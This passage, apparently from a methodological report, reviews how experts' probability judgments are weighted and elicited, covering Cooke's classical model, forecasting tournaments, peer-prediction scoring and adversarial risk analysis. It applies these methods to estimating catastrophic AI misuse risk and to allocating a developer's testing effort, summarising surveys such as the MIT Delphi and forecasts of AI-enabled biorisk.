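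Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied the leave-one-out test to 40 studies. Performance weighting's score dropped considerably on the removed questions, and it no longer clearly beat equal weighting. Both methods did significantly better than the best expert alone. Lin and Cheng doubted whether seed questions were worth the extra effort. Colson and Cooke reply that this test has the same bias as Clemen's, and that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies.

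In a 2014 analysis, Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tested every possible split instead of choosing one, and performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke applied the same procedure to their own data and, after removing overlaps, found that it did better in 54 of 73 studies. Together with the tests on 80% splits, this is good evidence that performance weighting usually gets the higher combined score. However, Cooke is an author of most of the favourable analyses, and all of them use his scoring system, so the evidence would be stronger if others repeated the comparison with different measures.

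### Are the differences between experts real?

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among the panel's members, which created imaginary experts whose answers came from many different people. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the panels of imaginary experts.

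In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, when chance would produce two or three such studies. The very low scores were especially hard to reproduce by scrambling, which suggests that some experts are consistently bad. Cooke's 2022 update extended the test to 58 studies with similar results, and estimated that the differences between experts might be noise in a fifth to a quarter of the panels.

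Cooke and colleagues conclude that this also refutes the assumption that equal weighting is at least as good, but that doesn't follow. Even if experts differ consistently, ten questions can be too few to measure the differences well, and badly measured weights can make the combined estimate worse. An expert may also do consistently well on the seed questions because they suit that expert's speciality, and have no such advantage on the target questions. The scrambling test gives analysts a reason to look for good experts, but the tests on new questions are better evidence about whether weights help.

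### Studies in which the weights did not help

Some panels did worse with performance weights than with equal weights. In the "San Diego" study, which had eight experts and ten seed questions, performance weighting had a lower combined score than equal weighting no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights. When they used eight of the ten questions, its score was less than half that of equal weighting.

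A study of fistula, in which all eight experts scored poorly, gave a less consistent result. When Cooke set the weights from one or two seed questions, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 21 of 55 trials. When he and Colson set them from eight of the ten questions, it scored 43% higher. With panels this small, the result can depend on how the analyst runs the test.

Two studies in Cooke's 2022 update are closer to misuse. In one on political violence, with 16 experts and 21 seed questions, performance weighting lowered the calibration score from 0.44 to 0.13 and halved the combined score, even on the questions used to set the weights. In one labelled "GeoPol", with eight experts and 18 seed questions, it raised the calibration score from 0.20 to 0.43 and more than quadrupled the combined score. Weighting can do worse even on the seed questions because the model scores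 each expert separately and doesn't search for the best combination of weights. Two mediocre experts who err in opposite directions may be more useful together than one good expert.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the classical model to the Great Barrier Reef predictions from their IDEA study, using 13 questions with known answers. Performance weighting left the groups' typical calibration score at 0.36, the same as with equal weights, but the best-performing weights raised the typical information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. Because Hemming and colleagues set and tested the weights on the same 13 questions, the results would probably have been worse on new ones. They conclude that performance weighting can help, but that nobody can be sure in advance that it will.

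Analysts can partly guard against such failures by scoring the equally weighted answer as if it came from another expert, and using it if it scores better. Colson and Cooke also suggest testing performance weighting on held-out seed questions, and considering equal weights if its advantage disappears there.

*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applied five measures of statistical accuracy to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 classical-model studies and found that the measures behaved differently. An expert's weight may therefore depend partly on which measure the analyst chooses.

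### Weights from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments offer much more data on each person. In the best-known one, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran for five years, members of the public forecast current events. The winning team, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, used people's results to select a small group of "superforecasters" from a pool of more than 3,000. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. They take the project's success as support for performance weighting in general.

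A panel on a technical subject can't easily copy this approach. According to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, such panels don't have thousands of experts or years of data. People who are good at forecasting elections or conflicts also may not be as good at answering a question about malware.

Researchers often judge forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Cooke objects to weighting experts by such scores, and gives the example of two people who each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first person's probabilities exactly match how often it rains, so it rains on 15% of the days with a 15% forecast. The second person uses each probability as often as the first, but it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second person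 gets the better score despite being very poorly calibrated.

Cooke concludes from this that the score is unsuitable. But anyone who noticed the pattern in the second person's forecasts could use them to predict the weather perfectly. A developer that can correct forecasts afterwards, as tournament organisers with long records can, may prefer the person who knows more. A developer with only ten seed questions can't learn the correction, so it has more reason to value calibration.

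### The cost of seed questions

The main difficulty is finding good seed questions. They should come from the experts' own field, but the experts must not already know the answers. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for an elicitation with up to 35 target questions and at least a one-day workshop. They also advise having one or two specialists help write the questions, who then can't serve on the panel. Hemming and colleagues had trouble finding questions that would resolve within three to six months, even though scientists closely monitor their subject, the Great Barrier Reef. Relevant seed questions are even harder to find for attacks that have never happened.

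The elicitation itself also takes longer. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing out questionnaires. They prefer individual interviews, which reveal more of an expert's reasoning, or supervised meetings, which are faster. They consider finding qualified analysts the hardest requirement to meet, because an analyst has to understand p-values, information measures and scoring rules well enough to explain the method to the experts and the people who will use the results. Hemming and colleagues found the standard software, Excalibur, difficult and time-consuming to use.

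An organiser can get part of the benefit of performance weighting without seed questions by asking experts for full ranges and averaging the probabilities they give to each value. The common shortcut is to average their percentiles instead. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the shortcut gives 5 to 6, which neither believes, while averaging probabilities keeps both possibilities. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

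Cooke and colleagues made the same comparison for 570 seed questions. The typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the error of the equally weighted distributions by only about 12%, even though the weights came from the same questions. A developer that mainly needs a best estimate can get most of the gain by combining whole distributions with equal weights, which takes almost no extra work.

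## How can attacks that have never happened be weighted?

Researchers could test performance weighting on estimates of starfish numbers and contaminated beef samples because the actual counts later became available. There are almost no cases of catastrophic AI misuse to check experts' estimates against. A developer can instead score its experts on more common events or on how well they predict each other's answers. It can also choose tests that are worth running across a wide range of attack probabilities.

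### The rule of three

If each of n independent events has a probability of p, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest probability that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a record of no events:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, it takes about 300 non-events to show that a probability is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. An expert who estimated yearly probabilities for 30 scenario classes would need a century to collect 3,000 results.

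Ten seed questions can't show that someone is a good judge of rare events. Suppose one expert gives ten attacks a probability of 0.1% each and another gives them 10% each. The first expert's estimates imply a 99% chance that none of the attacks happens, and the second's imply a 35% chance, so that result would favour the first expert by less than three to one. If exactly one attack happens, the result favours the second by about 39 to one. A short record can therefore show that an expert's estimates are far too low, but it can't confirm that low estimates are right.

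Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't solve the problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can meet the usual definitions of calibration and still be unreliable for extreme outcomes. In the classical model, two experts might give the same quantiles, 20, 50 and 120, for the number of hospitals that will report a ransomware attack. One may see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the number will exceed 200, and the other a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will exceed 2,000. The model doesn't measure this difference, so both experts get the same score.

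The Brier score is little better. If the true probability is 0.1%, an expert who overestimates it tenfold, at 1%, can expect to score only (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008 points worse than one who gets it right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Seed questions for misuse

Several kinds of question about AI misuse do resolve within a year or so. Experts can predict how well models will score on a benchmark, how many cases of AI-assisted fraud an agency will record, or what uplift trials will find. In these trials, some participants get help from an AI model and others use only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well the two groups do at a safe stand-in for one step of an attack.

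Questions about benchmark results test whether an expert understands AI progress, but not whether they understand criminals. Questions about uplift trials are closer to the subject, but they leave out whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. Incident counts depend both on what attackers do and on how many victims notice and report it. It is probably best to use a mix of questions and score each kind separately, because an expert may be good at only one.

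Trials are expensive, but a developer doesn't have to run all of them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a suitable scoring rule still rewards honesty when an answer has only some chance of being checked. A developer could ask for predictions about 20 possible trials and then run two chosen at random.

It is less clear whether skill on such questions carries over to catastrophes. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about rare changes over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

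The best evidence on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that came true:

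| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave these results two and a half times as much probability on average as the superforecasters did. This is some reason to trust AI experts more about AI capabilities. However, the four results largely share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent observations. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while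 the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would give every unprecedented attack a probability of zero, so it would get an excellent score in most years but be useless to a developer.

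The institute also checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving the accurate forecasters more weight would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement about catastrophes. The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a better test.

### Predicting what other experts will say

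Even a promise to pay for accuracy later can backfire when the subject is a catastrophe. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. An adviser who can be paid only if the firm survives does best by answering zero. An expert on global catastrophes has much the same incentive.

An organiser can avoid waiting for outcomes by scoring experts against each other, but the simplest version, which rewards agreement, gives experts a reason to hide what they know. Lehmann describes two people who earn points if they give the same label to a picture of a lynx. One of them recognises it as an Iberian lynx, but will write "lynx" because the other probably won't know the species. On a misuse panel, an expert who knows of an unusual method of attack has the same incentive to give a more common answer.

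Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tried to reduce this problem by carefully choosing whose forecasts people must predict. They recommend dividing forecasters with strong track records into two teams and rewarding each forecaster for how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and be roughly right, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

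Their model assumes that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. Let t be a forecaster's own estimate, g the answer expected from the other team, α the importance the forecaster attaches to the truth and π the size of the prize. The best answer to give is then

f = (α · t + π · g) / (α + π)

If t and g are equal, the forecaster loses nothing by being honest. But the ninth expert in the earlier Delphi example believed the probability was 20% and might expect the others to say 0.2%. This expert's best answer is about 10% if the prize matters as much to them as the truth, and about 2% if it matters nine times as much. A larger prize encourages more effort, but it also puts more pressure on anyone with unusual knowledge to move toward the answer they expect from the others.

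Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the score depends on the team's median, so about half of the team must also accept the information and act on it. They are unlikely to do so if a biosecurity specialist refuses to explain an attack in writing.

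In a randomised experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, another competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. For best estimates, the median standardised errors (lower is better) were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, so predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as predicting reality. For the full set of percentiles, it worked somewhat worse (−0.51 against −0.61), which is less encouraging for estimating the tails of a distribution.

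Lehmann objects that this experiment did not test the proposed method. The participants were members of the public predicting the answers of a panel they had reason to think was better informed, so it made sense for them to look for the truth. Experts predicting their equals might behave differently, and might also be better at colluding.

A second study did use two teams of skilled forecasters, who predicted in August 2020 how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their members' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by late September. Forecasters who are scored on how well they agree can therefore score well even when they share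 a mistake. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, though the differences were small on average.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also predicted each other's long-term forecasts. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, according to the report introduced in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They may have generally better judgment. But people with extreme views may also overestimate how many others share them, which would lower their scores whether or not their views are right. A developer that weighted forecasts by these scores could discount the high estimates it most needs to investigate.

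*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using such scores more widely, for example to measure how well people predict which explanations others will find insightful and which countermeasures others will think effective. An organiser could use these scores to help find people who understand both sides of a dispute, without using them to settle it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

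In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that can reward minority answers. In his "Bayesian truth serum", each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. If a share x of people choose an answer and the average prediction, a geometric mean, was y, everyone who chose it receives

ln(x / y)

points. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose a panel answers whether a certain attack is feasible with current models. Everyone predicts that 10% will say yes, and 20% do. Those who said yes get ln(0.20 / 0.10) ≈ 0.69, and those who said no get ln(0.80 / 0.90) ≈ −0.12. The minority wins because its answer was more common than expected.

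Answering honestly is the better strategy because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the attack is feasible will expect more colleagues to say "yes" than a sceptic will. The expert should therefore expect the average prediction of "yes" answers to be too low, which makes "yes" the better answer.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Ray Weaver and Prelec tested whether the method makes people more honest. They asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and participants who were paid by their scores made fewer such claims. However, nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented attack in the way they know whether they recognise a name, so experts can answer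 honestly and still be wrong.

Prelec and two colleagues proposed a related method in 2017 for finding the right answer to a question. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the group chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong, so "no" is more common than predicted. This method could help when a few experts know of a method of attack and realise that their colleagues don't, but a few experts with the same false belief would produce the same pattern.

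Prelec's guarantee also assumes a large group, and on a panel of nine, one vote changes the result by 11 percentage points. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers, and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. He advises against using them in policy or business yet, partly because participants struggle to understand most of them. For now, a surprisingly common answer on a misuse panel is a good reason to interview the people who gave it, but not to give their answers more weight.

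### Asking for very small probabilities

How an organiser asks for a small probability can change the answer far more than any weighting scheme. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a survey in which several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers later showed the same people about ten events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

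This doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believed. The examples may have helped them understand small numbers, or may have pulled them toward the numbers shown. In a follow-up without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one left. The original comparison changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't separate their effects. Experts with settled views may be less easily influenced, but the researchers hadn't tested this when Karger gave the interview.

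Karger suggests testing different ways of asking for probabilities on rare events whose rates are known. He tried this informally with his interviewer, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is one person's answer, but an organiser could run the same test on a whole panel in a few minutes and keep the format that gives the most accurate results. Choosing a format this way needs much less data than ranking the experts.

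Coarse scales make the problem worse. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, rounded tournament forecasts to seven equal categories. Rounding worsened the superforecasters' average Brier score by 10.4%, but that of untrained forecasters by only 0.5%. The lowest category covers 0% to 14%, so all tail scenarios would fall into it. An organiser needs a scale that separates 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

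Breaking a threat into paths can also mislead people. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found that seeing a low probability for each path can make the outcome seem unlikely, even when the probabilities add up to a substantial total. Moritz Ingendahl attributes the error to people not following the rules of probability when they combine the numbers. If ten mutually exclusive paths each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%, but a reader may remember only a list of improbable events. Experts should estimate the probability of each path, and the analyst should add them up.

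### Attackers who adapt

A more basic objection is that an attack has no fixed probability to estimate, because attackers, unlike failing equipment, can study a risk assessment and change their plans. In 2008 the US National Research Council raised this problem in its review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The department had treated terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use, as chance events with probabilities supplied by experts. The council recommended modelling these choices as the decisions of intelligent adversaries, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

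An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Experts think that 90% of attackers on hospitals will use ransomware, which would cause 100 units of harm, and that 10% will blackmail staff, which would cause 80. Either attack succeeds half the time. A developer can put all its effort into preventing ransomware, which cuts that attack's success rate to 10%, or split its effort and cut both rates to 30%.

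| Safeguards | Expected harm if attackers keep to their plans | Expected harm if attackers choose the most harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 50 |
| All on ransomware | 13 | 40 |
| Divided between both | 29 | 30 |

Concentrating on ransomware is clearly better if the probabilities are fixed, but most of the benefit disappears if attackers can switch. Dividing the effort is better if the chance of them switching is above about 62%.

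Gerald Brown, a member of the council's committee, and Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2011 that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because attackers may act on information the experts don't have. Suppose experts correctly judge that each of ten methods has a 10% chance of working. A defender might conclude that an attack has a 10% chance of success. But an attacker who can test all ten in advance will use one that works, if any does. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Brown and Cox recommend decisions that hold up under a range of assumptions about what attackers know.

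Supporters of using probabilities have replied that this criticism applies only to bad models. Barry Ezell and colleagues argued in 2010 that analysts can work out attackers' choices in a separate model and use the results as probabilities. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks had described one way to do this in 2009, called adversarial risk analysis. The analyst lists what attackers might want, know and be able to do, and assigns a probability to each possibility. A computer then draws one combination at random, finds that attacker's best option and repeats this thousands of times. If blackmail is the best option in 40% of the draws, it gets a probability of 40%. The analyst repeats the calculation for each set of safeguards, so the probabilities change with the safeguards.

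This approach answers the objection to fixed probabilities, but it replaces one set of unverifiable estimates with another. Experts on attackers' goals have no better record of outcomes to learn from. Attackers may also try to predict the defender's reasoning, and the analyst has to decide how many rounds of this to model. The approach is most useful for well-resourced groups that plan carefully. Many fraudsters probably choose whatever is easy and familiar, so a fixed estimate may be adequate for a few months. Any panel can make a simple improvement by asking conditional questions, such as how likely blackmail would become if the developer blocked ransomware.

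### Dividing the testing effort

A developer doesn't need precise probabilities if the same tests are worth running across the whole plausible range, but it does need to know what a test could change. Elga et al. (2025) studied how people divide a budget among several possible disasters. If sᵢ is the chance of avoiding disaster i with no spending and aᵢ is the improvement from spending the whole budget on it, the best plan funds the disaster with the lowest sᵢ / aᵢ first. Suppose the full budget could reduce one disaster's probability from 10% to 9%, or another's from 2% to 0.5%. The ratios are 90 and about 65, so the whole budget should go to the less likely disaster.

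The same reasoning applies to testing. Suppose a developer has 100 days to test four scenario classes, W, X, Y and Z. For each class, it can build a safeguard that costs 5 units and prevents all the harm. A test takes at least 20 days and shows which of two possible probabilities of an attack is correct. In classes W, X and Y, the two probabilities are equally likely to be correct. In class Z, most experts think the attack is practically impossible, but one gives it a 2% probability, and the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that this expert is right.

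| Class | Possible yearly probabilities | Harm if it happens | Possible expected harms | Average expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 35% or 45% | 20 | 7 or 9 | 8 |
| X | 18% or 22% | 20 | 3.6 or 4.4 | 4 |
| Y | 0.5% or 1.5% | 600 | 3 or 9 | 6 |
| Z | 0% or 2% | 1,000 | 0 or 20 | 2 |

Dividing the days in proportion to average expected harm gives W 40 days, X 20, Y 30 and Z 10. Class Z doesn't get enough time for a usable test. If the developer had used the experts' median instead, Z would have had an expected harm of zero and received no days.

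The value of information is how much a test is expected to improve the developer's decision. It is zero for W, because the safeguard is worth building whether the expected harm is 7 or 9. It is also zero for X, where the safeguard costs more than it could save. For Y, a developer without a test would build the safeguard and gain 6 − 5 = 1 unit on average. With a test, it would build only if the expected harm is 9, for an average gain of 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 2, so the test is worth 1 unit. For Z, a developer without a test would build nothing. A test has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing a gain of 20 − 5 = 15, so it is worth 1.5 units, which makes Z the most valuable class to test even though it has the lowest expected harm.

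A developer often can't say how likely a lone expert is to be right, but it can see that the experts disagree. It could therefore reserve 20 days for the class with the widest disagreement and divide the other 80 by expected harm:

| Rule | W | X | Y | Z | Value of usable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 |
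| Expected harm, with 20 days reserved for disagreement | 32 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 2.5 |

*Days of testing for each class, and the expected benefit in units of harm.*

The reserve allows enough time for a usable test of Z and achieves as much as the value-of-information rule. It gives up only the test of X, which could not have changed the decision. The reserve is less useful if the lone expert is probably just careless. If the expert had a 1 in 100 chance of being right, testing Z would be worth only 0.15 units. A reserve could also encourage experts to exaggerate to get their own subject tested, so the developer should hear their reasons before allocating the days.

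The zeros for W and X depend on the assumption that safeguards work without testing, but a developer that builds a safeguard for W has to test it. Attackers may also move to a class if they learn that it gets no attention, which is another reason to keep some effort on every class.

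## What have experts estimated about AI misuse?

To allocate its testing time according to expected harm, or to how much experts disagree, a developer needs initial estimates. Since 2025, several research groups have asked panels how likely catastrophic AI misuse is. The answers range from a fraction of a percent a year to more than 20% over five years, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions asked.

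### Disagreement before chatbots

Specialists in biological weapons disagreed about the likelihood of an attack long before anyone asked them about AI. In 2015, Crystal Boddie and three colleagues published a Delphi study in *Science* in which 59 experts estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. The estimates covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, mentions a survey published by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005, in which experts gave a 50% chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years.

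The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked a narrower question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports its forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the population:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |

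The experts' estimates for 2030 and 2050 were about five times as high as the superforecasters'. At most 14 specialists in biological risk answered these questions, so replacing a few of them could have changed the gap considerably. The gap still shows that two well-informed groups can answer a precisely worded question very differently.

### The MIT Delphi

The largest recent panel covered AI risks of every kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used 24 risk categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published AI risks. Participants rated only the categories they said they knew about, so each had between 34 and 163 raters. They rated each category by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible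 to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. After each round they saw the others' answers and reasons, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

The researchers averaged the probabilities that participants gave to the catastrophic level. In a "business as usual" scenario with no new AI-specific safeguards, 18 of the 24 categories averaged at least 10%. The category for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm averaged 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. "Dangerous capabilities", which covers misuse as well as accidents and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, averaged 21.5%. In a second scenario, where organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, both averages fell to about 12%, and all 24 categories stayed above 5%.

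These numbers depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, and at that rate a million deaths would be more than 80 times as bad as the smallest financial catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert who added up losses over the five years would still reach the new threshold much sooner than one who pictured a single event. A category of risk that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by 2030 even if nothing changed.

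The answer format may also have raised the estimates. People tend to start from an even split, which gives each of the five levels 20%, and the two highest averages are close to that figure. An expert who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would also have found that awkward to express with 100 points. Participants weren't necessarily guessing, though, since the averages for other categories were lower, and the order of the categories may still be informative.

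Participants disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and the averages don't show this. Saeri and colleagues have published the data, so a developer can check whether a 21% average reflects broad agreement or a few very high answers. The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, because some members nominated themselves and all rated their own specialities. The researchers acknowledge both problems and warn that their panellists were not forecasters with a track record.

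A developer also cannot combine the 18 categories into one probability, because the result depends on how much they overlap. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all described the same few events, it could be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and weapons.

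The study also doesn't measure uplift, since neither scenario is a world without AI. In a comment on Slattery's announcement of the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they wouldn't change much, AI may simply have become associated with risks that already existed. Asking half of the panel about all causes and the other half about AI would have tested this.

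The fixed list is the bigger limitation for a developer looking for novel misuse. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts three of the 24 categories under malicious use: disinformation and surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud and manipulation. Nothing on the list can be novel to a developer that already works from the repository, and the list has no "other" category for what it omits. The categories are also too broad to guide testing. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone actor with an ordinary chatbot, and the 21% can't be divided between them. The written reasons are a more likely source of new scenarios, since participants could use them to describe the events they had in mind.

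### Epidemics and what AI might change

A narrower question gives a developer more to work with. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI passed particular tests, or if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards. According to the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert gave these estimates:

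| Condition | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are closed model weights, protection against attempts to get around a model's refusals, and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards together would remove about 90% of the added risk. The superforecasters' estimates for the AI capabilities were similar to the experts', whereas the two groups' estimates differed fivefold in the 2022 tournament.

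Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' own figures then implied that the risk was 1.5%, not 0.3%. If q is the probability they gave to AI passing the test by early 2026, and x is the risk if it didn't pass, a consistent forecaster's overall estimate is

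0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × x

Once the test has been passed, q is 1 and only the 1.5% remains.

In late 2025 the institute surveyed a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel's median estimate for a very similar event was again 0.3%, without the predicted jump. The comparison is rough, because the two panels were partly or wholly different people and some of the later panel may not have known about the o3 result. Still, it is a reason to doubt that experts can predict how a test result will change their own estimates. They may also have decided, once a model passed, that the test mattered less than they had thought.

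The later survey accompanied a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some of them without their biological safeguards. Before the results came out, the panel predicted how many would complete all three core tasks:

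| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, but it would almost certainly have detected a true rate of 27%. Virologists made the worst predictions, perhaps because people with years of practice forget how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, but the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

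When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The spread then narrowed, but this may be partly because the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, which usually brings estimates closer together in Delphi surveys.

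The panel also said that the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. So a fivefold increase in the success rate would only slightly more than double the risk. These figures are consistent if novices account for about a third of the original risk. Multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 2/3 + 5/3, or about 2.3 times the original risk.

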